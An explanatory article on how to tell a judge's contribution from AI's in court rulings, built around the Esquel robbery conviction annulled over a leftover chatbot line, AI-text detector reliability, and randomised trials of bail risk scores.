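# Telling the judge's part from the machine's part in a court ruling

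## How a judge and a machine come to share a ruling

Judges in several countries now use software when deciding cases and writing rulings. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, others find statutes and earlier cases, and chatbots like ChatGPT can now draft the ruling itself. Once the judge signs, the whole document is legally the judge's. A convicted person, a lawyer or a higher court may want to know which parts came from the judge and which from the machine, but they usually have little evidence to tell them apart. In one Argentine case, the machine's part was discovered only because the judge forgot to delete a line.

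### The Esquel case

On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of an apartment in Esquel, a town in the Patagonian province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri, sitting alone, convicted a man of the robbery and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison. The man appealed. His lawyer argued that the evidence against him was worthless and that three witnesses put him at work near another town. The appeal went to three judges of the local criminal appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel. Their ruling, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), sets out what they found when they read the conviction.

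The appeal judges regarded two pieces of evidence as central. The first was footage that police had collected from cameras at three addresses near the apartment. An officer who watched it said he recognised the defendant, along with a Renault Clio like the one the defendant usually drove. The second was a forensic expert's comparison of the footage with photographs of the defendant, his clothes and the car. The expert could not do a proper comparison by measurement with images of that kind, but thought the man in them looked very like the defendant. The defence challenged the footage because it had seen no formal records of how the police extracted it. It challenged the expert's report because the report was dated 8 January, while the defence had been notified of an examination on 3 January. The defence said this change deprived it of the chance to attend.

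Richeri rejected both objections in point IV of his ruling, on the ground that the defence had not shown how either irregularity had harmed it. He had left this line just above the heading of point IV (translated): "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste:".

The appeal judges read the line as an AI assistant's reply. One of them, Martín Zacchino, considered whether a subordinate had drafted the passage, but Richeri had no such staff, and the "neutral" Spanish struck Zacchino as typical of these programs. Richeri had disclosed nothing, so nobody knew which program he had used, what he had typed into it or what came back. Zacchino wrote that without this information the court could not determine how much of the text was the machine's and how much the judge's. Richeri might have used the tool to tidy his own writing, or he might equally have fed it the facts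 and let it come up with the legal answer. Whatever sources had once supported the passage were also gone, as the words "without citations" indicated, so readers could not check them.

Point IV had other oddities. Richeri referred to the footage as "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino pointed out in a footnote that the prosecution never played it at the trial. A text generator with no record of the hearing could easily make that mistake, and so could a busy judge. Point IV also ended by holding the evidence valid for an evaluation "in the following pages", although that evaluation had already served as the basis of the decision. It looked to Judge Carina Estefanía as though Richeri had weighed the evidence before asking whether it was admissible.

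On 15 October 2025 the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel unanimously annulled the conviction on its own initiative, since the defence had never raised the AI point. It ordered a new trial before a different judge, barred the prosecution from showing there the footage it had failed to show the first time, and referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court, which supervises its judges. Estefanía added that without the leftover line the appeal judges would never have discovered the use of AI.

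Using AI did not in itself break the rules. On 1 April 2025, two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had adopted its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which allow judges and court staff to use text generators for tasks such as drafting and summarising. The directives also require a trained person to review every output, require users to protect personal data, and forbid anyone to delegate a judicial decision to the software.

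The annulment lasted five months. The prosecutors complained to the same highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed it on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The Tribunal reasoned that an appeal court reviews a judge's written reasons, that the deliberation behind them is secret, and that a judge need not account for the materials consulted. Breaking the AI directives might be a failure of duty, but under Chubut's procedural code a ruling can be annulled only if the irregularity seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or concretely harmed a party, and the Tribunal found neither. It sent the case back to a newly composed appeal panel to decide the defence's original objections.

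The two courts hardly differed on the facts. The appeal judges thought the ruling could not stand because nobody could reconstruct how point IV came about. The Superior Tribunal accepted that reconstructing it might be impossible but thought this did not matter.

The referral survived the reversal, according to Giammalva Bonfigli's law-journal article on the case, *Copiar y pegar* (2026). Later, on 19 November 2026, the province's Magistracy Council, which examines complaints of misconduct against judges, shelved a complaint against Richeri, according to Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026). The three lawyers behind that complaint had accused him of, among other things, selling litigation courses online and posting improper remarks about his superiors. The newspaper did not list the AI-assisted ruling among the charges, so the Council's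 decision did not clear him of wrongdoing in that ruling. Unfamiliarity with computers seems an unlikely explanation for the slip, because Richeri had worked as a prosecutor on a specialised cybercrime team and taught courses on digital evidence, as La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported.

### What a ruling contains, and what an appeal is

A ruling is a court's decision as issued. It has an outcome, which is what the court orders (prison, release, payment of damages), and reasons, which are the findings of fact, readings of law and inferences the court gives to justify that order. In Esquel, Richeri announced the conviction aloud at the end of the trial and delivered the written reasons later, as the law allowed.

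A judge's reasons are a justification offered to the public, and they need not record how the judge came to a view. Zacchino quoted a legal scholar's point that a ruling lacks reasons if the judge never expresses the reasoning in it, however impeccable that reasoning was. The constitution of Chubut requires judges to give logical and legal grounds for what they decide, and a conviction without them can be annulled. So a machine might influence what the judge orders, or it might supply the justification for an order the judge had already settled on.

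An appeal is a request to a higher court to check a ruling. The appeal judges normally work from the trial record and the lower court's reasons instead of starting afresh, and they defer to the lower court more on some kinds of question than on others (lawyers call the degree of deference the standard of review). Hernán Dal Verme, the third judge on the Esquel panel, described his task as judging the judgment. In Argentina a convicted person has a constitutional right to this review, which explains why the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel declined to answer the defence's objections itself. If the panel regarded point IV as no answer, its own answer would have been the first, and the defendant would have lost the right to have that answer reviewed.

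### Where the software comes in

A decision aid here means any software whose output a judge consults or uses in reaching or writing a ruling. The term covers three different kinds of product.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. A program calculates it by comparing facts about the person, such as age and criminal record, with data on what happened to other people. The judge gets a figure or a label like "high risk", but no draft text.

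Research tools find statutes, earlier rulings and commentary. Older ones return a list of documents, which the judge has to read. Newer ones may also answer a question in prose, which makes them harder to distinguish from text generators.

A text generator is built on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. It can summarise a file and draft or rewrite a passage. It can also invent a precedent that sounds real, an error known as a hallucination.

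Kolkman and other researchers divide judging into five stages: inventory, selection, assessment, decision and editing. The judge takes stock of what is in the file, picks out the facts and law that matter, weighs them, reaches a conclusion and writes it up. A chatbot that summarises a file helps with inventory, but it also affects selection, because the judge may never see what the summary leaves out. A research tool mostly affects selection. A risk score does part of the weighing in the assessment stage. Text generators are harder to place because a judge can use the same program at any stage.

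The Esquel panel had much the same difficulty. If Richeri wrote his own answer to the defence and asked a chatbot to smooth the prose, the machine edited his work. If he pasted in the objections and asked for a reply, the machine assessed them and perhaps decided on them too. Either request could have produced the same line about a re-edited point IV.

It is hard to find out how often judges do any of this. The most reliable figure comes from Río Negro, the province just north of Chubut, where the judiciary counts its rulings. In the first half of 2026, its administrative courts issued 4,373 rulings, 3,461 of them (79%) with AI assistance, according to BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). The share a year earlier was 56%.

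Of the 4,373 rulings, 3,791 were of a summary type in which a court orders payment based on the creditor's papers and the debtor can object afterwards. Only 87 were final judgments. The judiciary's own computing department built the tool to speed up the collection of unpaid taxes. It checks the debtor's details and the amount claimed, makes sure that no inheritance or bankruptcy proceedings are open, and prepares a ruling for the judge's signature. This takes about three minutes, whereas staff used to need about an hour. BarilocheOpina's numbers show how quickly assisted rulings can become the norm once a court system builds the assistance into its routine, but not that machines draft four-fifths of the contested decisions in Río Negro or that judges elsewhere use AI at anything like this rate.

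The Río Negro count works because the court supplies the tool and can log its use. The court's statistics don't capture a judge's use of a chatbot in a browser, so researchers have to ask judges about it. In 2026 a team at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges and received 112 replies. Random sampling is a strength because a survey open to any interested judge tends to attract enthusiasts and fierce critics. With 112 replies, though, chance alone gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way on a figure near one half.

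The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger worry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of those who answered, 56 judges, had used AI. The true share among all 502 judges in the sample could then be anywhere from 11%, if none of the judges who didn't reply had used it, to 89%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much an estimate depends on the assumption that judges who reply resemble judges who don't.

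Judges' own accounts of their AI use also have limits. A judge may not realise that a familiar research product now includes a language model, or may not know what a law clerk used to prepare a memo. Some judges may prefer not to say. Even a candid answer describes a judge's general habits, which is of limited help in working out whether a machine contributed to a particular passage of one ruling.

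### Three questions in one

"Which part is the machine's?" contains at least three questions, though the Esquel judges mostly treated it as a single question.

A ruling made with a machine's help raises three separate questions. The first, authorship, is who or what composed the words. The second, causal influence, is whether the outcome or the reasons would have differed had the judge never seen the machine's output. The third, independent judgment, is whether the judge personally examined the issues and reached a conclusion on them, whoever drafted the text. People tend to confuse the first with the third and assume that the judge never thought about a paragraph a machine wrote. Giammalva Bonfigli has a good reply. Human assistants have long drafted rulings for judges to sign, and nobody seriously argues that those judges gave up their office.

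The questions have different answers for Point IV of the Esquel ruling. On authorship, the leftover line is strong evidence that at least some of the passage came from a chatbot, but how much is unknown. The word "re-edited" is ambiguous, since the earlier version might have been Richeri's own draft or chatbot output from a few minutes before.

However, the evidence leans against the chatbot having had a causal influence on the outcome. Before the trial, the judge in charge of the preliminary stage had refused in writing to exclude the expert's report over the mismatch of dates. And when Richeri announced his verdict orally, before issuing the written reasons, he said he had found both pieces of evidence valid. So he would quite possibly have convicted without the chatbot. This is not conclusive, because he could also have consulted it before the verdict. But the argument for admitting the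 evidence, which appeared in point IV, may have been the machine's. Dal Verme went back to the record and found that Richeri had given no such argument in the oral verdict.

The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel had the least evidence about independent judgment. A judge who signs a page with a chatbot's cover note still on it has plainly not read that page with care, and Estefanía concluded that Richeri's supervision was missing or deficient. That is a fair inference about the final check, but the note is weaker evidence of whether Richeri had thought the objections through beforehand. A judge can work out an answer properly, have a chatbot polish it and then paste it in carelessly, or proofread a machine's answer closely without ever asking whether it is right.

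Other decision aids produce other combinations. A judge inclined to release a defendant might see a score marked "high risk", order detention instead, and personally write every word of the reasons. The machine would then have changed the outcome without writing any of the ruling. Whether the judge exercised independent judgment depends on whether they asked what the score was based on and how well it fitted this defendant, or simply deferred to it. In a Río Negro tax case, the reverse may be true. The software prepares the document, but if the debt is real and the papers are in order, a judge working by hand would presumably have ordered the same payment.

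Disclosing a machine's answers doesn't by itself show how much they influenced a ruling. Giammalva Bonfigli contrasts Esquel with a Colombian case about whether an autistic boy's family had to share the cost of his therapy. The judge in that case asked ChatGPT questions and printed them, with the answers, at the end of the ruling. Any reader can see which words in that appendix are the machine's, but would need other evidence to learn whether the judge would have decided differently without them or had already worked the matter out alone.

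## Who wrote the words

A Colombian judge printed ChatGPT's answers at the end of a ruling, so readers didn't have to guess what it had written. Most rulings have no such appendix, so a reader who wants to know who wrote a paragraph has little to go on except the paragraph itself.

It makes more sense to ask who wrote each passage than who wrote the whole ruling, because one document can contain a clerk's summary of the facts, a page from a lawyer's brief, a chatbot's account of the case law and the judge's own conclusion. Single paragraphs can be mixed too. Whoever writes a paragraph, judge or chatbot, is still its author if the other only fixes the commas, but there is no obvious point at which heavier editing changes who the author is. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), which covers what language experts can tell a court about disputed texts, suggests that courts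 may have to ask how much the machine contributed, and in what way, instead of treating AI involvement as a yes-or-no matter.

### Mixed authorship before AI

Judges have never written everything they sign. In US federal courts, law clerks, often recent graduates, commonly write the first draft of an opinion. Judges also copy from the parties. Three political scientists, Ryan Black, Ryan Owens and Patrick Wohlfarth, used software to measure how closely opinions and orders signed by 42 federal appeals judges, aged 40 to 88 at the time, matched the briefs (written arguments) that lawyers had submitted in the same cases. According to ABA Journal's *How federal appeals judges' opinions change as they get older*, the older judges' opinions resembled the briefs modestly more in their general language. They also contained more passages copied word for word, though this difference was smaller.

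The researchers mainly suspected that ageing judges take mental shortcuts, but they offered other explanations. Judges appointed in earlier decades may always have borrowed more. Experienced lawyers may know how to write for judges they have long appeared before, or older judges may be better at spotting a good brief. A copied sentence is the lawyer's whichever explanation is true, but the reason for copying matters a great deal to whether the judge exercised independent judgment. A judge who copies an argument after recognising it as the best one available has done the job, but one who copies it to save effort may not have.

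Some trial judges sign whole orders drafted by a lawyer. In a Georgia divorce case, a court did this without noticing that the draft cited cases that did not exist. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* reports that John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, expects more such cases wherever busy judges rely on lawyers for proposed orders. A chatbot's words can therefore end up in a ruling by a judge who has never used one. Analysis of the text alone could not distinguish that ruling from one where the judge had prompted the chatbot.

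### Inferring an author from the text

Analysts have three main methods: comparing a text with a person's earlier writing, training a program to separate human from machine prose, and estimating how much of a large collection of texts a machine wrote.

Style comparison is much older than AI. An analyst gathers texts that each candidate author certainly wrote and counts features that writers rarely think about, such as sentence length or how often they use "while" and "upon". The analyst then checks whose profile the disputed text fits best. By 2013, researchers were using the method on unsigned judicial opinions. To look for machine-written text, one would compare a judge's new opinion with the judge's older ones and look for a sudden change in style.

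A judge's older opinions contain the prose of former clerks, so they are not a clean sample of the judge's own writing. Clerks often stay only a year or two, and a sudden change in style may just mean that a new one has arrived. Style also depends on the kind of case. *Determinants of Writing Style on the United States Circuit Courts of Appeals* (Budziak, Hitt and Lempert, 2018) analysed 11,771 opinions and found that the characteristics of the case and the judge explained far more of the variation in style than any strategic wish to please or persuade a particular audience. Differences between judges help the method, but a judge who turns from drug sentences to a patent dispute may look like a different writer.

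A trained classifier needs no earlier writing by the judge. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built one for written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. They began with texts from before the chatbot era, which they could safely assume people had written. They had a language model summarise 1,400 of these in each language and then, in a new session, had a model write a full text from each summary. This gave them human and machine versions on the same subjects. They then trained a program on both sets to find the word patterns that separate them.

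The researchers had also set aside texts from 2021 and most of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they could count any that the classifier labelled as machine-written as false alarms. When they ran it on newer texts, it showed a steady rise in machine writing in both parliaments. Every machine text in the training set came from a short summary, so the classifier learned to recognise statements that a model had written from scratch. The set had no examples of a politician's own draft polished by a chatbot, which is a different kind of text.

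The classifier most researchers have used on legal writing is Pangram, a commercial product. It divides a document into segments, scores each one and reports what fraction looks machine-written. Its maker says a score of 30% on a ten-page paper probably means that about three pages have patterns typical of a language model. People easily misread the score as a 30% chance that a machine wrote the paper. The company puts the classifier's false-alarm rate at roughly 1 in 10,000.

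The third method estimates the machine's share of a whole collection without settling who wrote any one document. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of the documents. It catches a share *s* of those that really contain AI text (the catch rate) and wrongly flags a share *a* of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). If *p* is the true share with AI text, then

*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*, which gives *p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

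If a detector flags 10% of a collection, catches 80% of AI texts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true share of AI texts is about 11%. This estimate doesn't require knowing which flags were wrong. But it is only as accurate as the detection and false-alarm rates used, and both can change from one kind of writing to another.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) averages the fractions that the detector Pangram reported for more than 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, most of them government bodies. The average was close to zero in 2021. By 2026 it had reached 5% for the American sources, with a margin of error from 1% to 11%, and 7% for the Chinese ones. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose work Pangram partly funded, advise researchers to report trends across many documents and to avoid confident claims about single ones.

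The share of documents containing AI text can differ greatly from the share of words a machine wrote. When the legal scholar Julian Nyarko ran Pangram on articles in top law reviews, 9 of 273 from 2025 (3.3%) showed some sign of AI, but the estimated share of AI-written words across all 273 was only 0.2%. In 2026, 25 of 165 articles (15.2%) contained AI text, according to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026). Readers of a headline about "15% of articles" could easily assume that a machine wrote those articles in full.

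### Editing, translation and boilerplate

Editing can change an AI detector's score even when the author stays the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 documents before and after editing by a professional academic service. After editing, some detectors gave lower AI scores and others gave higher ones, and heavier editing went with larger shifts. The shifts were big enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors. A clerk's careful polishing could affect an opinion's scores in much the same way. It also makes style comparison less reliable, because it mixes the clerk's habits with the judge's.

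Editing can also hide a machine's work. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and other work in which accuracy fell on texts that mixed human and machine writing. Detectors seem to differ a lot, since Atkinson and O'Bryan cite evaluations in which Pangram held up well against paraphrasing. But they also say the technique still needs to be improved to distinguish drafting from editing. Until it is, estimates for whole collections have the same weakness. If judges began using a chatbot to tidy the prose of their own drafts, the estimated AI share could rise even though judges were composing as much as before.

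Translation complicates the question of authorship. If a judge writes a ruling in one language and a machine translates it into another, the machine has chosen all the words, though their meaning comes from the judge. Comparing the translation's style with the judge's earlier rulings would be pointless, because the habits measured are specific to a language. A classifier might flag the translation as machine-written, which would be right in a sense, but a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the machine had also supplied the ruling's content.

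Even without translation, detectors can fail badly outside English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) tested widely downloaded public detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of human-written passages as machine-written. On average it gave human text higher AI scores than machine text, so it performed worse than chance. Detectors that the researchers trained on Kazakh were much better at ranking machine text above human text. But they still made mistakes on writing from new sources, because the cut-off score that had worked on the training material no longer fitted.

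In Esquel, the appeal judges used no detector. Zacchino relied partly on the passage's "neutral" Spanish, but the evidence on whether people can recognize machine text by its style is mixed. Suvanto and colleagues cite experiments in which people identified machine text 50% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, although other research has found that people who often write with ChatGPT are good at it. The leftover line about copying and pasting was far stronger evidence than the style.

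Boilerplate, the stock wording that courts repeat from case to case, makes the writer of legal prose harder to identify. Every judge on the court uses it, so an analyst can't learn a judge's personal style from it. It also gives a classifier less to work with, and commercial detectors may have had little legal writing in their training data, as Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains. Pangram advises against screening template-based writing. The debt rulings in Río Negro, which software fills in from a standard form, are therefore among the least suitable texts for a detector. The court's own log is direct evidence of when it used the tool.

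Ordinary opinions are more promising because they are long, mostly in full sentences, and contain a good deal of original argument between stretches of boilerplate. Researchers have to measure how far these advantages make up for the boilerplate by testing on opinions themselves.

### Measurements on court filings

Most of the careful measurements so far concern the documents people file with courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied US federal court complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they drew 200 complaints from a public archive by picking a random day and then a random civil case from that day. They removed the header added by the court's filing system and ran the remaining text through Pangram. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram returned any score above zero, so one suspicious passage in a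 long document was enough.

Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere between about 13% and 24%, but chance can't plausibly account for the rise. The older complaints are the best part of the design because Pangram almost never mistook pre-2023 complaints for machine writing. Long-standing quirks of legal prose therefore can't explain why it flagged 36 of the 200 complaints from 2026.

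Georgetown Law objects that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often, and that many people who sue without a lawyer are not native speakers. The older complaints only partly answer this objection. Volunteers, mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers, upload the documents in the archive, and Shah and Levy acknowledge that it contains too few complaints from people without lawyers. They reasonably infer that 18% is probably an underestimate if such people use AI more than lawyers do. But the shortage also means that the single false alarm in 800 came from a sample written largely by lawyers. The false alarm rate could be higher for immigrants who write complaints alone, and this sample is poorly suited to measuring it.

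Style indicators are an alternative to commercial detectors. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses a set of them to measure how closely complaints resemble AI drafting, with a threshold based on what was normal before generative AI. An outsider can at least see which features put a complaint over such a threshold, which is harder with a commercial detector.

Stanford researchers studying complaints in four state courts found an extreme case of the threshold problem. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Someone could have picked a setting to show that AI was used in few of the complaints or in nearly all of them.

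To choose between settings, the Stanford team needed filings that they knew to be partly machine-written. They found them in a database of cases in which judges had caught people citing authorities that did not exist. Such citations are about as close to proof of AI use as a finished document normally offers. The team added controls to make a benchmark for testing detectors. Pangram and another detector either failed on it or needed extensive tuning. The team then estimated the share of new complaints that looked more like the filings with invented citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

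In Santa Clara the share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives the same proportion for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, leaving out debt-collection cases. This is about twice Shah and Levy's figure, but the two studies cover different courts and kinds of case and use different methods, so they don't contradict each other. The Stanford benchmark is also biased toward careless users, because people who file invented citations have usually not checked the machine's work. A careful user's filing may look quite different. The team calls its estimates conservative, and they would be if the method misses careful users.

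### Measurements on opinions

Findings about complaints don't automatically apply to opinions, because clerks edit opinions, some judges borrow from briefs, and the stock passages are different. In a mid-May 2026 social media post, *A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed*, the economist Golub (2026) wrote that a magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma had issued such an opinion the week before. The post gives no source for "half". Detectors produce fractions of this kind, so it is safest to treat the claim as a detector reading that is open to dispute.

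Even an accurate reading could have several explanations. A clerk may have drafted half the opinion with a chatbot, or the judge may have written all of it and had a chatbot smooth some sections. The judge may also have copied from a brief that a lawyer wrote with AI, which becomes more likely as more filings contain AI text. The reading may also be wrong. It would be unfair to name the judge based on that number alone.

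Invented citations are better evidence, in both opinions and complaints, because an invented case is hard to explain without a machine somewhere in the process. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reported that in October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose orders had cited parties, quotations and a case that did not exist. But the person who used the machine may have been a lawyer, as the Georgia divorce shows.

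### How far to trust a single flag

When a detector flags a court opinion for AI text, the chance that the flag is right depends on how common AI text is in court opinions, as well as on the detector's false-alarm rate.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 opinions, or 2%, contain AI text and that the detector catches 80% of those. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration. The detector then correctly flags 160 opinions and misses 40. If its false-alarm rate is 1 in 800, as it was for the older complaints, it also wrongly flags about 12 of the 9,800 opinions without AI text, so 93% of its 172 flags are right. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100, it wrongly flags 98 opinions, and only 62% of its flags are right.

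| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Pangram's own estimate) | 160 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 800 (Shah and Levy's older complaints) | 160 | 12 | 93% |
| 1 in 140 (worst case consistent with those complaints) | 160 | 70 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 160 | 98 | 62% |

The table includes the 1-in-140 row because a rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain. If the true rate were as high as 1 in 140, a sample of 800 could still produce only one false alarm by luck. So even for complaints, 30% of the detector's flags could be wrong under these assumptions. The false-alarm rate may also be different for opinions. In the Kazakh study, a cut-off that suited one set of human writing did not suit another.

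The 2% could also be badly off. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey had used generative AI in their work, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), but a judge who has used it for research may never have put any of its output into an opinion. At the favourable rate of 1 in 800, a flag would be right 56% of the time if 1 opinion in 500 contained AI text, and more than 99% of the time if 1 in 5 did.

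Courts could easily reduce much of this uncertainty, because decades of opinions from before ChatGPT are public. Before relying on a flag, an analyst can run the same detector, with the same settings, on several hundred older opinions by the same judge or court. If it flags none of 300, the false-alarm rate for that kind of writing is probably below 1%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 opinions. Few judges write that many, but a whole court system could supply them.

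### From the words to the decision

If a detector had correctly flagged point IV of the Esquel ruling as machine-written, the appeal judges would have learned only what they had already worked out from the leftover line. The flag would not have helped them determine who chose to convict, because a judge can decide the outcome alone and leave all the writing to a chatbot.

A flag is more useful as a reason to ask questions. An appeal court or disciplinary body can then ask the judge what happened or look for the chatbot's records. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* makes a related point about rules that require writers to disclose AI help. If judges had to label the passages a machine wrote, experts could check those labels, which is usually easier than working out a text's origin without any.

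A clean result can also mislead. In the worked example, an opinion that passes the detector has about a 0.4% chance of containing AI text, down from 2% before the test, but this covers only the wording. A judge could ask a chatbot which side should win and why, find the answer convincing, and write it out in their own words. The argument, and perhaps the outcome, would then have come from the machine, even though style comparison would correctly identify the judge as the author and a classifier would correctly find no machine text. The judge might do this without meaning to hide anything, since people often paraphrase what they have read.

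## Whether the machine changed the outcome

To find out whether a chatbot's advice changed the outcome, one would have to know what the same judge would have ordered in the same case without it. The difference between that order and the actual one is the advice's causal influence.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls the judge's decision with the machine's recommendation *D*(1) and the decision without it *D*(0). Only one of the two can be observed in any single case, because a judge who has read a risk score can't decide again as if they hadn't. Researchers therefore compare groups of cases. If they show the output to judges in cases picked at random and withhold it in the rest, the two groups should be alike on average. A difference in what the judges order, if it is too large to be chance, must then come from the output.

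The words "same judge" in the definition matter because different judges often decide similar cases differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same outcome as in his or her own earlier cases 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. Comparing a judge who uses a tool with a colleague who doesn't would therefore reveal very little about the tool.

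The 76% figure also makes it harder to tell whether the machine changed the outcome. Some of the mismatches must come from differences between the cases that the court's data did not record, but others may come from inconsistency, since a judge might have decided the same case differently on another day with no software involved.

### A trial with real defendants

The best evidence on risk scores comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there sets the terms for releasing the person until trial. The judge can order a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before being released.

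The decision aid was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American risk score. It combines nine factors covering criminal history and age, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these ratings and other information, such as the type of charge, into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

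*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The researchers therefore knew the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it, and could check how often the judge's order would have matched it anyway. Their results cover 1,891 first-arrest cases from the first year. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report for the same cases.

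| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds ordered | 705 | 705 |
| Orders that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail ordered where the formula recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail ordered where the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Judges happened to order exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. But with the printout, judges ordered cash bail more often where the formula recommended it and less often where it recommended a signature bond, and these two shifts almost cancelled out in the total. Chance could explain the smaller shift, but it is a less likely explanation for the overall rise in agreement with the formula, which was 5.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about four.

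Judges who did not see the PSA still agreed with its recommendations about 70% of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, mistakenly gives 70% as the rate at which judges who had the PSA "follow" its recommendations. By the trial's counts, that rate is 75.5%. The mistake is easy to make, and it shows why agreement is poor evidence of influence, since judges who never saw a recommendation could not have been following it.

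It is not surprising that people and formulas agree so often. Manchanda and colleagues set aside the decisions that no simple rule could explain. For most magistrates, they could reproduce at least 85% of the rest with a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters like age, pending cases and earlier revocations. A risk score uses much the same facts.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because people given cash bail were never tested on a signature bond. But since staff had in effect assigned the printouts at random, the groups with and without a printout should contain the same share of people who would have behaved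 well. If the share who received a signature bond and behaved well is two points lower in one group, the share who got cash bail unnecessarily must be two points higher in that group.

Using this method, the researchers found no significant difference in error rates with and without the PSA. The tool could still have changed the outcomes of individual cases if it led judges to correct some mistakes and make an equal number of new ones, which would leave the error rate the same.

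The trial is an imperfect test of the score because the printout also listed the criminal history behind the ratings, and that information may account for part of the printout's effect. Also, a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may gradually learn what it tends to recommend and apply this in the other half, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues checked whether the printout in one case affected decisions in others, and the evidence supported their assumption that it did not, but such a check could miss slow learning. They also stress that their data were preliminary.

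### Automation bias and overrides

The most common worry about giving scores to judges is automation bias, which means relying on automated advice even when other information ought to raise doubts. The bias does not appear to have been strong in Dane County. The PSA recommended cash bail in 35% of the cases where judges had the printout, but judges ordered it in only 26% of them, barely more than the 25% without the printout. This restraint was probably for the best, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

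Results from other places are mixed. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, aiming to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, reports that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found the score changed sentences for defendants labelled low risk relative to those labelled high risk. But judges systematically departed from its recommendations, showing more leniency to young defendants and less to black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. As in Wisconsin, individual sentences changed although the total stayed flat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the score's effect shrank over the years, whereas it should have grown if judges were coming to depend on the score more.

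In Travis County, Texas, by contrast, the score seems to have worked as officials intended. The county began providing risk assessments for 75% of defendants in January 2013, and judges then ordered less detention and more release without payment. In a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Polk County, Iowa, the score led judges to order both more release without payment and more high cash bonds. Nielsen and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 1.4 million people, in which risk scores slightly reduced detention. The reduction was no longer statistically significant once the analysts removed 11 studies with a risk of bias.

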